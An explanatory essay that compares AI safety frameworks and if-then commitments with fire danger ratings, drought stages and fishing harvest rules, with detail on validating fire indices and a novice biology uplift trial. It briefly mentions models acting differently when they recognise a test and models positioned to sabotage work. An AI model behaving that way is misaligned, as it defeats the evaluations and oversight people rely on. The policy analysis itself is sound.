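# AI deployment restrictions that tighten and relax with measured risk: lessons from fire danger ratings, drought stages and fishing limits

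## How restrictions tied to a measured danger work

A restriction tied to a measured danger limits some activity when a measurement crosses a level officials chose in advance, and eases when the measurement recovers. Fire agencies use such rules to ban campfires, water utilities to limit lawn watering, and fishery managers to cut catches. The rules are attractive largely because people decide how much danger justifies how much restriction while conditions are calm and the restriction is not yet burdening anyone. Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published similar policies for their own models. When a model shows a dangerous ability, the company is supposed to put protections around it or hold it back.

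### The loop

Rules of this kind all work in a loop. Officials measure one or more indicators, which are quantities they treat as signs of danger, such as the dryness of grass, the water left in a reservoir or a model's score on a hacking test. If there are several, a formula combines them into a single number, called an index. Officials compare the indicator or index with the trigger, the value at which a restriction begins or changes, and impose, tighten or lift the restriction accordingly. Then they observe the effect and measure again. They also revise the rule itself from time to time, for example because the trigger was too low or the restriction did too little.

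To decide whether to ban open fires, for example, an agency combines forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind with the dryness of the vegetation into a fire danger index. If the next day's value passes the trigger, the agency bans open fires for that day. The ban reduces the number of sparks but has no effect on the weather, so the index stays as high as it would have been without the ban. The ban ends when the forecast improves.

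Drought plans usually have several stages, each stricter than the last. Suppose a utility enters Stage 2, which limits lawn watering to two days a week, when its reservoir drops below 50 percent full. If it also left Stage 2 at 50 percent, a wet week could lift the restriction and a dry week could bring it straight back. A plan can avoid this with a separate exit rule, such as requiring the reservoir to be 60 percent full for thirty days before officials lift the stage. The gap between the conditions for entering and leaving is called hysteresis. At 55 percent, a utility whose reservoir is falling has not yet reached Stage 2, while one whose reservoir is refilling is still in it, so the stage depends on past readings as well as the current one. Here the restriction also affects the indicator, because less lawn watering leaves more water in the reservoir.

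Fishing limits can change gradually rather than in steps. A harvest control rule is a formula, agreed in advance, that turns an estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit. In an invented but typical example, the fleet may take 20 percent of the stock when it is 100,000 tonnes or more, and that share falls in a straight line to zero at 20,000 tonnes. At 100,000 tonnes, the catch limit is 20,000 tonnes. At 60,000 tonnes, the share is 10 percent and the limit is 6,000 tonnes, so a stock 40 percent smaller means a limit 70 percent lower. As the stock recovers, the same formula raises the limit without anyone having to decide that the emergency is over.

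Any trigger will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm is a restriction imposed without the danger, such as a fire ban on a day when nothing would have burned. A missed alarm is a danger with no restriction in place. Moving the trigger makes one of these errors rarer and the other more common. Officials may also override the trigger, which means departing from what it calls for. People who dislike the restriction may game the indicator by changing it, or what it covers, without changing the danger. For example, a skipper who leaves part of the catch out of the logbook is gaming the stock estimate. Fisheries scientists can study many of these problems together before a rule goes into use. They simulate decades of fishing under the whole rule, including errors in the surveys and the effect of each year's catch on the next survey's results. This method is called closed-loop simulation, or management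 strategy evaluation in fisheries.

### If-then commitments

The nearest equivalent in AI is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay deployment or development until it does. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the harm a model can do, such as filtering its answers, limiting who may use it, or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.

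In Karnofsky's example of advice on weapons, the tripwire, the primer's term for the named capability, is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model had that ability could deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and could store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that could not meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development earlier, at the first warning signs. The storage condition exists because anyone who holds the weights can undo a model's training to refuse. It is hardest to meet for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them after release.

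The ideal test of whether a model is near the tripwire would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially something harmful. These range from slow and expensive laboratory work with a harmless substitute for a pathogen to sets of questions about chemistry and biology. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing is much weaker evidence that a model is near it. Karnofsky allows for missed alarms, since a model that looks incapable may succeed with better prompts, more training or extra tools, and for false alarms, since a model that looks capable may only be repeating answers from its training data. To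 reduce missed alarms, the primer proposes a buffer, so that the developer acts when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for clear proof that the model has crossed it.

The arrangement also has a political advantage, because people who expect the capability soon and people who never expect it can accept the same commitment. The doubters think it will require little of them beyond the testing. But the arrangement provides less room for easing than a drought plan, which can relax restrictions as reservoirs refill. The safeguard stays for as long as the model has the capability, and a trained model does not lose an ability on its own.

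Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies along these lines when Karnofsky wrote. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve developers with one. Such a policy is usually called a safety framework, and in it a company publishes which capabilities call for which safeguards.

### What triggers what

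OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest of the three to a system of stages. Version 2, dated April 15, 2025, sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if, among other things, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model must have security controls and, for weapons and cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse before outside users get access. A Critical model must also have safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and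 security controls that would meet the Critical standard.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets an alert threshold ahead of each of its Critical Capability Levels. Each Critical level is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. The levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The alert threshold is meant to give notice that a model may reach the Critical level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, the company carries out an analysis and draws up a response plan, in most cases with added security or limits on deployment. The company may wait until a model has reached the level to decide on specific measures. The April 2026 version added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover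 lesser but still significant risks at a lower level of ability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, includes separate assessments against the Critical and Tracked levels for weapons, so the scheme is in use.

The link between "if" and "then" is loosest in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. For each of four thresholds, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. A model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons calls for the company's "ASL-3" protections, which consist of filters, access controls, searches for ways around the filters, and security measures. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong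 to more kinds of use. For models in a position to sabotage important work, the company mainly plans to report on their abilities, their tendencies and its own monitoring. The threshold for automating research has the longest list of measures, including security research, centralized logs of all critical development work, and outside review.

Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide column if other developers don't, because if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections could set the pace. The first version of the policy was firmer. It committed Anthropic to pause if adequate protections were not ready before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI.

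### Numbers and judgment

Under a simple drought plan, anyone who can read the gauge can tell which stage applies. None of the company frameworks works that way, though OpenAI's comes closest. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds," which are scores set in advance to signal that a model may have reached a capability threshold. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results alongside everything else known about the model and makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory work or testing by outside experts. The company's leadership then makes the final decision on safeguards. Because methods of drawing out a model's abilities keep improving, OpenAI treats any one test result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

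The definitions do contain some numbers, nearly all about AI research. One of OpenAI's Critical signs is a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic counts its research threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one, and progress compounds. If more computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain per year, the combined yearly gain is 9-fold, and it would have to reach 81-fold. The pace is compared with both the expected pace and the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research.

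That is a number, but someone still has to estimate the old pace, the new pace and the share that automation explains. The weapons thresholds have no such figure and depend on whether a model can "significantly help." Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Google DeepMind allows expert opinion into its alert thresholds and admits that its assessments "often involve some level of subjective analysis." These judgments have become harder as models have become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research under the policy then in force, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like."

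Relying on judgment can be reasonable. Fire and drought officials do it too, and following a bad index to the letter can do more damage than sensibly ignoring it. But outsiders can see when officials override a rule tied to a public number, whereas a holistic judgment gives them nothing to compare the decision with.

### Easing the safeguards

Each framework leaves some room to relax restrictions, and all of them take rival developers into account. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm it, then OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to back that up. This rule does allow restrictions to relax, but it is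 triggered by greater danger in the world. A water utility would be following the same logic if it eased its limits because the next town had stopped rationing. That makes some sense if both towns draw on one lake and one town's restraint no longer saves much water.

In its ordinary decisions about whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider what similar public models can do and how well protected they are, because it holds that one more such model adds little risk. It can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, provided that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. Recalibrating after a false alarm is normal, but a company that does so while waiting to release the model has a conflict of interest.

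Anthropic's wording on weapons, by contrast, allows the details of the ASL-3 protections to change but commits the company to keeping them at least as robust. Its clearest condition for ending a restriction is in a separate promise to delay development and deployment as needed. That promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay ends when Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, even if the danger has not fallen.

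A working exit rule appeared in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI set a condition for restarting paused work. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Without waiting for proof, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned run was still on hold. Each paused piece of Astra work could restart once staff had moved it into an environment that met the new standard, and safety research had priority. Under the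 new system, when monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff also have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive, and they are expected to stop the activity if they cannot. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors.

So the restriction eased while the measured danger was, if anything, rising. By September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* appeared, the company had concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Work resumed because the protection had improved, although the model was at least as capable as before. The episode is not clean evidence for the trigger, since OpenAI was also responding to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also had not written the whole response in advance. In its 2025 framework,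 OpenAI expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but in mid-August it was still promising a revision. In late September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

Fire agencies, water utilities and fishery managers have had decades to learn from their own rules how well an index tracks the danger, where to set a trigger, when to lift a restriction, how strict to make it, and what happens when officials overrule it or people cheat. AI developers have had frameworks for only a few years and revise them often, and a threshold has changed what they did only a handful of times. Which parts of the older rules also work for AI?

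## How a fire danger index is built and checked

The rest of a restriction rule depends on the number that triggers it. Fire agencies have rated danger with meters and indices since the 1930s, and researchers have compared the ratings with records of thousands of fires. Some indices tracked one kind of danger well but another poorly, and some worked in one landscape but gave misleading ratings in another.

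### From weather to a number

Until September 2022, Australian agencies rated fire danger with two indices, one for forest and one for grassland, which the forester A. G. McArthur developed from studies of fires in the 1950s and 1960s. The forest index estimates how hard it would be to put out a fire in the day's weather. Dowdy, Mills and colleagues (2009), in *Australian fire weather as represented by the McArthur Forest Fire Danger Index*, give the usual equation:

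FFDI = 2 × exp(−0.450 + 0.987 ln D − 0.0345 H + 0.0338 T + 0.0234 V)

T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, H is the relative humidity in percent, V is the wind speed in kilometres per hour and D is the drought factor. "Exp" means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets, and "ln" is the natural logarithm.

The drought factor, one of the four inputs to the fire danger index, is itself a small index. It runs from 0 to 10 and represents how much of the fuel on the ground is available to burn after recent rain and heat. It depends partly on how dry the soil is, which agencies calculate from weather records with one of two formulas. The formula that Tasmania uses tends to produce a higher danger index than the other. Dowdy and colleagues describe an earlier study in Western Australia that compared both formulas with the moisture of real logs at three sites over 18 months.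 Tasmania's formula did better, but both underestimated how much the logs dried.

On a day with a drought factor of 10, a temperature of 40°C, 15 percent humidity and a wind of 40 km/h, the drought term adds 2.27 to the exponent, temperature adds 1.35 and wind adds 0.94. Humidity subtracts 0.52 and the constant subtracts 0.45, leaving 3.59. Raising e to that power gives about 36.3, and doubling it gives an index of 73. On McArthur's original scale, 0 to 5 is Low, 5 to 12 Moderate, 12 to 24 High, 24 to 50 Very High, and above 50 Extreme. With half the wind, the same day would score about 46 and drop from Extreme to Very High. A day with the same drought factor but 25°C, 40 percent humidity and a 15 km/h wind would score 10, which is Moderate.

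Because the terms are added inside the exponent, each one multiplies the index. An extra 30 km/h of wind roughly doubles it, as does a rise of about 20°C or a 20-percentage-point drop in humidity. The same change in weather therefore adds far more points on a bad day than on a mild one. Ten more km/h of wind would raise an index of 73 to 92, but an index of 10 only to 13. Dowdy and colleagues found the index most sensitive overall to wind, then humidity, then temperature.

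The US National Fire Danger Rating System has more parts. *Modernizing the US National Fire Danger Rating System (version 4)* (Jolly, Freeborn and colleagues, 2024) describes how it takes readings from more than 2,200 weather stations and estimates the moisture in four sizes of dead wood and two kinds of living plants. It then weights these estimates by the local vegetation to produce several measures of danger. More than 95 percent of users choose either the Energy Release Component, which estimates how much heat a fire front would give off per unit of ground, or the Burning Index, which is proportional to flame length. The system dates from 1972 and was not revised between 1988 and version 4. Throughout that period, someone had to enter a daily cloud-cover code at every station. These entries were costly and often subjective, and the system could not produce a rating without them. Version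 4 uses measured sunlight instead.

### Comparing a day with local history

A value of 73 means little to someone who does not know the usual weather of the place, so US agencies often set their triggers by percentile, the share of past days with a lower value. Texas A&M Forest Service (2025) gives the example of the Fort Davis weather station, which has 5,000 daily Burning Index values from 14 years. Ten percent of them are 60 or higher, so 60 is the 90th percentile. Only 3 percent are above 74, so 74 is the 97th. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which sets common standards for US fire agencies, uses these two percentiles as the default thresholds in its guidance, *Fire Danger*. The Bureau of Land Management uses the 80th and 95th.

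Staff can build a whole scale from the same two values. As a starting point, NWCG's *Fire Business Thresholds* (2023) begins the second of five danger classes at a quarter of the 90th-percentile value, the third at half of it, the fourth at the full value and the fifth at the 97th percentile. At Fort Davis the classes would begin at 0, 15, 30, 60 and 74. NWCG's *Defining Breakpoints and Thresholds* (2020) distinguishes these "climatological breakpoints," which come from weather records alone, from thresholds that staff set by comparing the index with the fires they have had to deal with. Under the 2023 guidance, staff use their best judgment where the index and the fires do not match well.

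Australia's experience shows why local history matters. Dowdy and colleagues studied six severe fires from 2001 to 2006, each of which broke through containment lines, spread into the treetops or did something similar.

| Fire | Index | Class on the original scale | Local percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warragamba, New South Wales | 74 | Extreme | 99.8 |
| Wangary, South Australia | 63 | Extreme | 99.5 |
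| Canberra | 58 | Extreme | 99.8 |
| Bridgetown, Western Australia | 40 | Very High | 99.9 |
| Scamander, Tasmania | 36 | Very High | 99.9 |
| Wilsons Promontory, Victoria | 25 | Very High | 98.7 |

The index varied threefold across the six days, but each day was among the worst 2 percent for its location. At Scamander, gusts above 100 km/h drove the fire across roads and rivers, and it destroyed 17 homes. The index that day was well below 50, the original national threshold for a fire weather warning. Most of Tasmania never reached 50 in the eight years of data. The state had lowered its own threshold to 24, partly because serious fires were happening at that level and partly because the public would hardly ever have heard a warning if the threshold had stayed at 50.

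A percentile measures how unusual a day is, which is related to danger but different from it. Every place has the same share of days above its 97th percentile, even places that barely burn, so Dowdy and colleagues treat a high percentile as a good sign of severe conditions only where severe fires are known to occur. They also chose the six days because there was a fire. Each location would have had nearly 60 days above the 98th percentile in eight years, and the table doesn't cover the others. Percentiles also depend on which years of records are used. As the climate gets hotter and drier, more days pass the old 97th percentile, and an agency that updates its records will raise the trigger and make the same dangerous weather look normal again.

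In Australia's new system, a district's rating comes from the 90th percentile across its map cells on the day, according to *An Explanation of Fire Weather District Ratings Calculations* (2026) from AFAC, the national council of fire and emergency services. This keeps a few extreme spots from setting the rating for the whole district. Unlike a historical percentile, it doesn't compare the day's conditions with past ones.

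### What the index is supposed to predict

An index should pass four tests before officials use it to restrict anyone. The outcome it is meant to indicate must be defined, and someone must have checked the index against that outcome. If officials intend to use it outside the conditions it was built for, it must be valid there too. It must also be accurate at the time scale of the decision, which for a campfire ban is a single day.

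A fire danger index could be checked against several outcomes. *A framework for defining fire danger to support fire management operations* (Hollis, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) identifies five things that people mean by fire danger: how a fire would behave, how hard it would be to control, what harm it would do, how likely one is to start, and how much fuel is available to burn. McArthur's index mainly covers behaviour and control. It leaves out the chance of ignition, and its ratings do not correspond well with losses to communities. The correspondence is better for the worst disasters. Historically, Australian fires that killed five or more people occurred on days when the index was above 50 at 1 p.m., but most days above 50 may pass without a death.

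Above 50, the index was little help in fighting fires. When Hollis and colleagues asked managers what changed between an index of 60 and one of 100 or more, the managers mentioned staff readiness, public warnings, fire bans and park closures, but could not name any difference in how fires behaved or in the options for controlling them. For the new system, the researchers looked for points where something practical changes. The lowest is where a fire can keep itself going. In forest they put this at about 100 kilowatts per metre of fire front, and a weaker fire will probably go out by itself. The top category describes fast-growing fires with a high probability of loss of life and property. Someone at a fire can compare it with such a description and judge whether the forecast was right.

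How well a fire danger index performs can depend on which outcome it is checked against. Walding, Williams and colleagues (2018), in *A comparison of the US National Fire Danger Rating System (NFDRS)*, compared eight years of US ratings with records of when fires started and how large they became. The number of fires peaked at middling to low danger, but final fire size rose steadily with every index they examined. The ratings would therefore seem to fail as a forecast of the number of fires, although part of the reason may be that middling days are more common than extreme ones. They were a fairly good guide to when a fire was likely to grow large, though less so in the South and East, where they matched the fire records more weakly.

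For a fire ban, fire size is probably the better outcome to check the index against, because a ban is most useful on days when a spark could become a large fire, even if fewer fires start on those days. An agency deciding where to station patrols against careless campers might care more about ignitions. AFAC's *AFDRS FISI Workshop findings* (2025) describes Australian work on separate indices for ignition, suppression and impact.

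### Checking the ratings against fires

Australia tested a prototype of its new fire danger rating system during the southern fire season of October 2017 to March 2018. Grootemaat, Matthews and colleagues recruited 71 experts from fire and land agencies for the trial (*Live trial performance of the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, 2024). When a wildfire or planned burn occurred, an expert used written descriptions of each category to rate how dangerous it had been, and the researchers compared that rating with the forecasts. The season produced 264 observations, few of them extreme, so the researchers added 72 from well-documented earlier fires. The resulting 336 observations came from a smaller number of fires, because one fire could supply up to ten.

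The prototype's category matched the experts' in 56 percent of cases, against 43 percent for the McArthur indices. Adjusted for chance matches, the scores were 0.45 and 0.23, where 1 is perfect. They differed more in the direction of their errors. The McArthur ratings were too low in 41 percent of cases and too high in 16 percent, while the prototype's were too low in 9 percent and too high in 35 percent. An agency that switched to the prototype would miss fewer dangerous fires but impose more unnecessary bans, and the percentage correct is not enough to judge whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

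The experts' ratings were also uncertain. Grootemaat and colleagues asked them to rate two written scenarios, and just over 20 people completed each. For an easily managed grass fire, all but two chose the same category on the new scale. For a more complex forest fire with little background information, answers on the new scale ranged from Category 2, where fires are generally easy to suppress, to Category 4, where crews must stop the fire early or face a large one. Answers on the old scale ranged from Low-Moderate to Extreme. If experts disagree that much about a fire, no index can agree with all of them, so the 56 percent agreement rate probably understates how good the forecasts were. The experts could also see the forecasts they were checking, which may have influenced their ratings.

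Firefighting also distorts the comparison, because an effective response to a high rating can make the index look less accurate. On a day with a high rating, crews may be on standby and put a fire out within minutes. The fire stays small, the expert gives it a low rating, and the forecast appears to have been too high. Some of the prototype's 35 percent may be errors of this kind.

Researchers can avoid the disagreement among experts by checking an index against fire records. Jolly and colleagues tested the new version of the US system this way, using data from 2003 to 2017 for six areas of national forest and grassland. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen day with a fire had a higher index than a randomly chosen day without one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect index would score 1. Across the areas, the best indexes scored between 0.647 and 0.915, depending on whether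 the task was to pick out days with any fire or days with a large one. In 24 comparisons with the 1978 version, the new one was clearly better in eight, clearly worse in two, and indistinguishable in 14.

Such scores depend heavily on which days are compared. The index separated days with a large fire from days with no fire well, but most days with no fire fall outside the fire season, so part of an index's score can come from its being higher in summer. Scores were lower when days with a large fire were compared with days with only smaller fires, which occur at the same time of year. This second comparison is closer to the problem an official faces in August, when it is already fire season.

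### Away from eucalypt forest and grass

McArthur's equation has no term for vegetation. He built the forest index for dry eucalypt forest 10 to 20 metres tall, with 1.25 kilograms of fine fuel on each square metre, and those conditions are fixed in its constants. Grootemaat and colleagues point out that only 7 percent of Australia's vegetation is forest and 61 percent is grass, which leaves 32 percent that the old indices may have misrepresented. The old system also represented some of the grass poorly, because it treated spinifex, which grows in separate hummocks, as a continuous field. In Tasmania's dense forests, the real fuel load was well above what the index assumed.

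The trial showed the effect most clearly in shrubland. Of the 18 observations there, the McArthur ratings were correct in 17 percent and too low in 78 percent, and their score after allowing for chance was zero. The prototype was correct in 61 percent. The McArthur index also had problems in forest, where it should have been strongest. It matched the experts 46 percent of the time there, compared with 54 percent for the prototype.

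The prototype described in *Australian Fire Danger Rating System* (Kenny, Matthews and colleagues, 2024) divides the country into cells 1.5 kilometres across, assigns each a fuel type, and applies one of eight models of how fire spreads. Some vegetation, including rainforest, wetlands and crops, had no model of its own, so the researchers adjusted the nearest match. They also used a moisture formula from Tasmanian buttongrass moorland for two kinds of shrubby country, although they acknowledged that the vegetation and climate were different. One was the shrubland where ratings improved so much. The other was mallee-heath, a semi-arid mix of low eucalypts and shrubs, where the prototype did slightly worse than the old system, with 40 percent correct against 47. With only 15 observations, the difference could easily be chance, but it shows why an index that is better overall still has to be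 checked in each place where people will rely on it.

The same problem arises on a larger scale when one country adopts another's index. Israel's weather service used the 1978 US system until recently and treated the whole country as covered in grasses and other soft-stemmed plants, despite its many woodlands. Guk, Bar-Massada and Levin (2025) tested the system's Burning Index on fires there from 2015 to 2023 in *Can the National Fire-Danger Rating System (NFDRS)-1978 of the United States*. For individual fires, the rank correlation between the index and the area burned was 0.27 in shrubland, 0.20 in herbaceous vegetation and 0.01 in woodland. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in rank, and 0 would be no match.

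Human activity was another local difference. Of the 1,788 fires with an exact date, 608 were in military training areas and another 130 were attributed to arson. A model that combined the index with vegetation, the moisture in living plants and distances to towns and borders explained 32 percent of the variation in area burned. That rose to 50 percent when the researchers left out the military and arson fires and those in pure grassland. The index was one of the two strongest predictors in the model, so it was useful, but using it well required adding information about the Israeli landscape.

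### Months and days

An index can be very accurate for a large group of fires and nearly useless for a single one. Riley, Abatzoglou and colleagues (2013), in *The relationship of large fire occurrence with drought and fire danger indices*, studied 5,976 fires of more than 1,000 acres in the western United States. For each fire, they averaged the Energy Release Component over the first seven days and converted it to a local percentile. The 95th percentile could be a value of 57 in one place and 89 in another. They then sorted the fires into 100 percentile classes and totaled the fires and area burned in each. The percentile accounted for 94 percent of the variation between classes in the number of fires and 92 percent in area burned.

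The 92 percent figure applies to fires pooled by percentile class, not to the size of individual fires, which was only weakly related to the raw index in the same data. Pooling many fires averages out differences in wind, terrain, firefighting and luck. The pooled result is still useful for choosing a trigger. Each percentile class covers roughly the same number of days, so the totals show how much more common large fires become as the index rises. Officials cannot use them to predict which days above the trigger will bring a large fire.

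Riley and colleagues also found that an index has to change about as quickly as the danger does. The Energy Release Component mostly reflects the previous six weeks of weather, about the time a thick dead branch takes to dry out. Rainfall in the current month was almost as closely related to the area burned. Rainfall over 24 months had practically no relationship with it, because a surface fire depends more on whether the dead wood is dry now than on long-term drought.

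In Israel, the Burning Index had a correlation of 0.18 with the area burned each day and 0.41 with the largest single fire each month. A monthly figure can help an agency decide how many seasonal crews to hire, but the agency needs a daily figure to decide when to ban fires. Guk and colleagues doubt that even the monthly result has much practical value if the daily correlation is so weak. They also caution that firefighting affects the area burned, and that the US system was designed to estimate how a fire could behave if it started, not how much land will burn. Longer periods do not always give stronger correlations, as they cite an earlier study in the northern Rockies that found stronger ones over shorter periods.

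A trigger might still work when the daily correlation is weak, because the correlation covers every day in the record, while a trigger only has to separate the dangerous days from the rest. In the Israeli data, days without fires mostly had an index below 60, and larger fires became more common as the index rose. An agency needs to know how many large fires happen above its proposed trigger, how many happen below it, and how many days of restriction the trigger would require.

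The agency also needs to check how accurate the forecasts are, because officials usually decide on a ban in advance. Walding (2018), in *Wildfire Danger in the USA*, found that next-day forecasts of the US indices were close to the later observations in most places, but tended to be too high when danger was low and too low when danger was high. A trigger that looks well placed on past observations can therefore miss some of the worst days when the agency applies it to forecasts.

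## What could serve as a measure of AI risk

Fire agencies can check a danger index against records of thousands of fires. An AI restriction could rest on any of five kinds of indicator: what a model can do on tests, how much it helps people in trials, how well its safeguards hold up, how many incidents occur, or how much harm results per unit of use. Like a fire index, each needs a defined outcome, a check against that outcome, validity in the conditions where officials will use it, and accuracy at the time scale of the decision. In general, indicators that measure harm more directly take longer to produce data, and some produce hardly any.

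### Risk indicators and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scheme starts with a risk tolerance, the highest risk that society will accept, preferably stated as the yearly probability of a given amount of harm. A key risk indicator measures danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well the protections work, such as how many times a month users get around a model's safeguards. Each indicator has a threshold, and each risk threshold is paired with a control threshold. Once a model reaches the risk threshold, its protections must reach the control threshold. If they can't, the company must pause development until they do.

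In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, the tolerance is a 1 percent chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. If a model solves 60 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the company must keep it at security level 3 on a scale of how hard the model is to steal. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the coding model a Cybench score of 22.5 percent, so the requirement would not have applied to it. Any two of the tolerance, the Cybench threshold and the security level determine the third. If society would accept only a 0.1 percent chance, the company would need either stronger security at 60 percent or a lower threshold.

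A trained model keeps its abilities, so of the two indicators, usually only the control indicator can improve, as it did before OpenAI restarted work on Astra.

The weak point is the link between the test score and the yearly risk. Campos and colleagues suggest establishing it by surveying experts in several rounds. The experts might decide, for example, which tasks a model would have to perform to raise the odds that a criminal group gets malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. Those tasks would then become the test, so a pass would correspond to an estimated increase in real-world risk. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links are still hard to establish. They would also prefer regulators to set the risk tolerance, as in aviation, where the US limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When they wrote, no AI developer had stated a tolerance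 in this form.

### Test scores

Of the four criteria, capability evaluations do best on time scale, because a company can run them before release and repeat them during training. Although the number of correct answers is well defined, the harm it is supposed to indicate is often poorly defined.

Human experts score 22.1 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, a set of questions about solving practical problems in a virus laboratory. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 67.4 percent for the new model, three times the expert score, but concludes from the company's tests of hazardous knowledge that the model would give a trained person only limited practical help. Both could be true, because a model that answers questions about an experiment well may still not be much help to someone carrying it out. The same model scored 90 percent on a multiple-choice test of hazardous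 biology, so a later model could score only slightly higher even if it were much more dangerous. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can check the scores more directly by measuring how much a model helps real people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

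The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instruction in biology and no protocols. Three core tasks stood in for the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

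Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within chance. But the trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. With only nine successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial needs roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

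The partial results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of people with AI succeeded and 55.3 percent of those without it did, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

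Even a benefit of that size is far less than one might expect from biology benchmarks, on which leading models were already beating experts. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did no better in cell culture. Hong and colleagues suggest that one reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can get a beginner through laboratory work. The trial didn't measure how much the same model would help a trained biologist, and it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

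In a companion study, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the share of people who succeeded, from 12 percent to 27 percent. Both figures were too high. This is a reason for caution about the approach of Campos and colleagues, which relies on expert judgment to connect a score with real-world risk.

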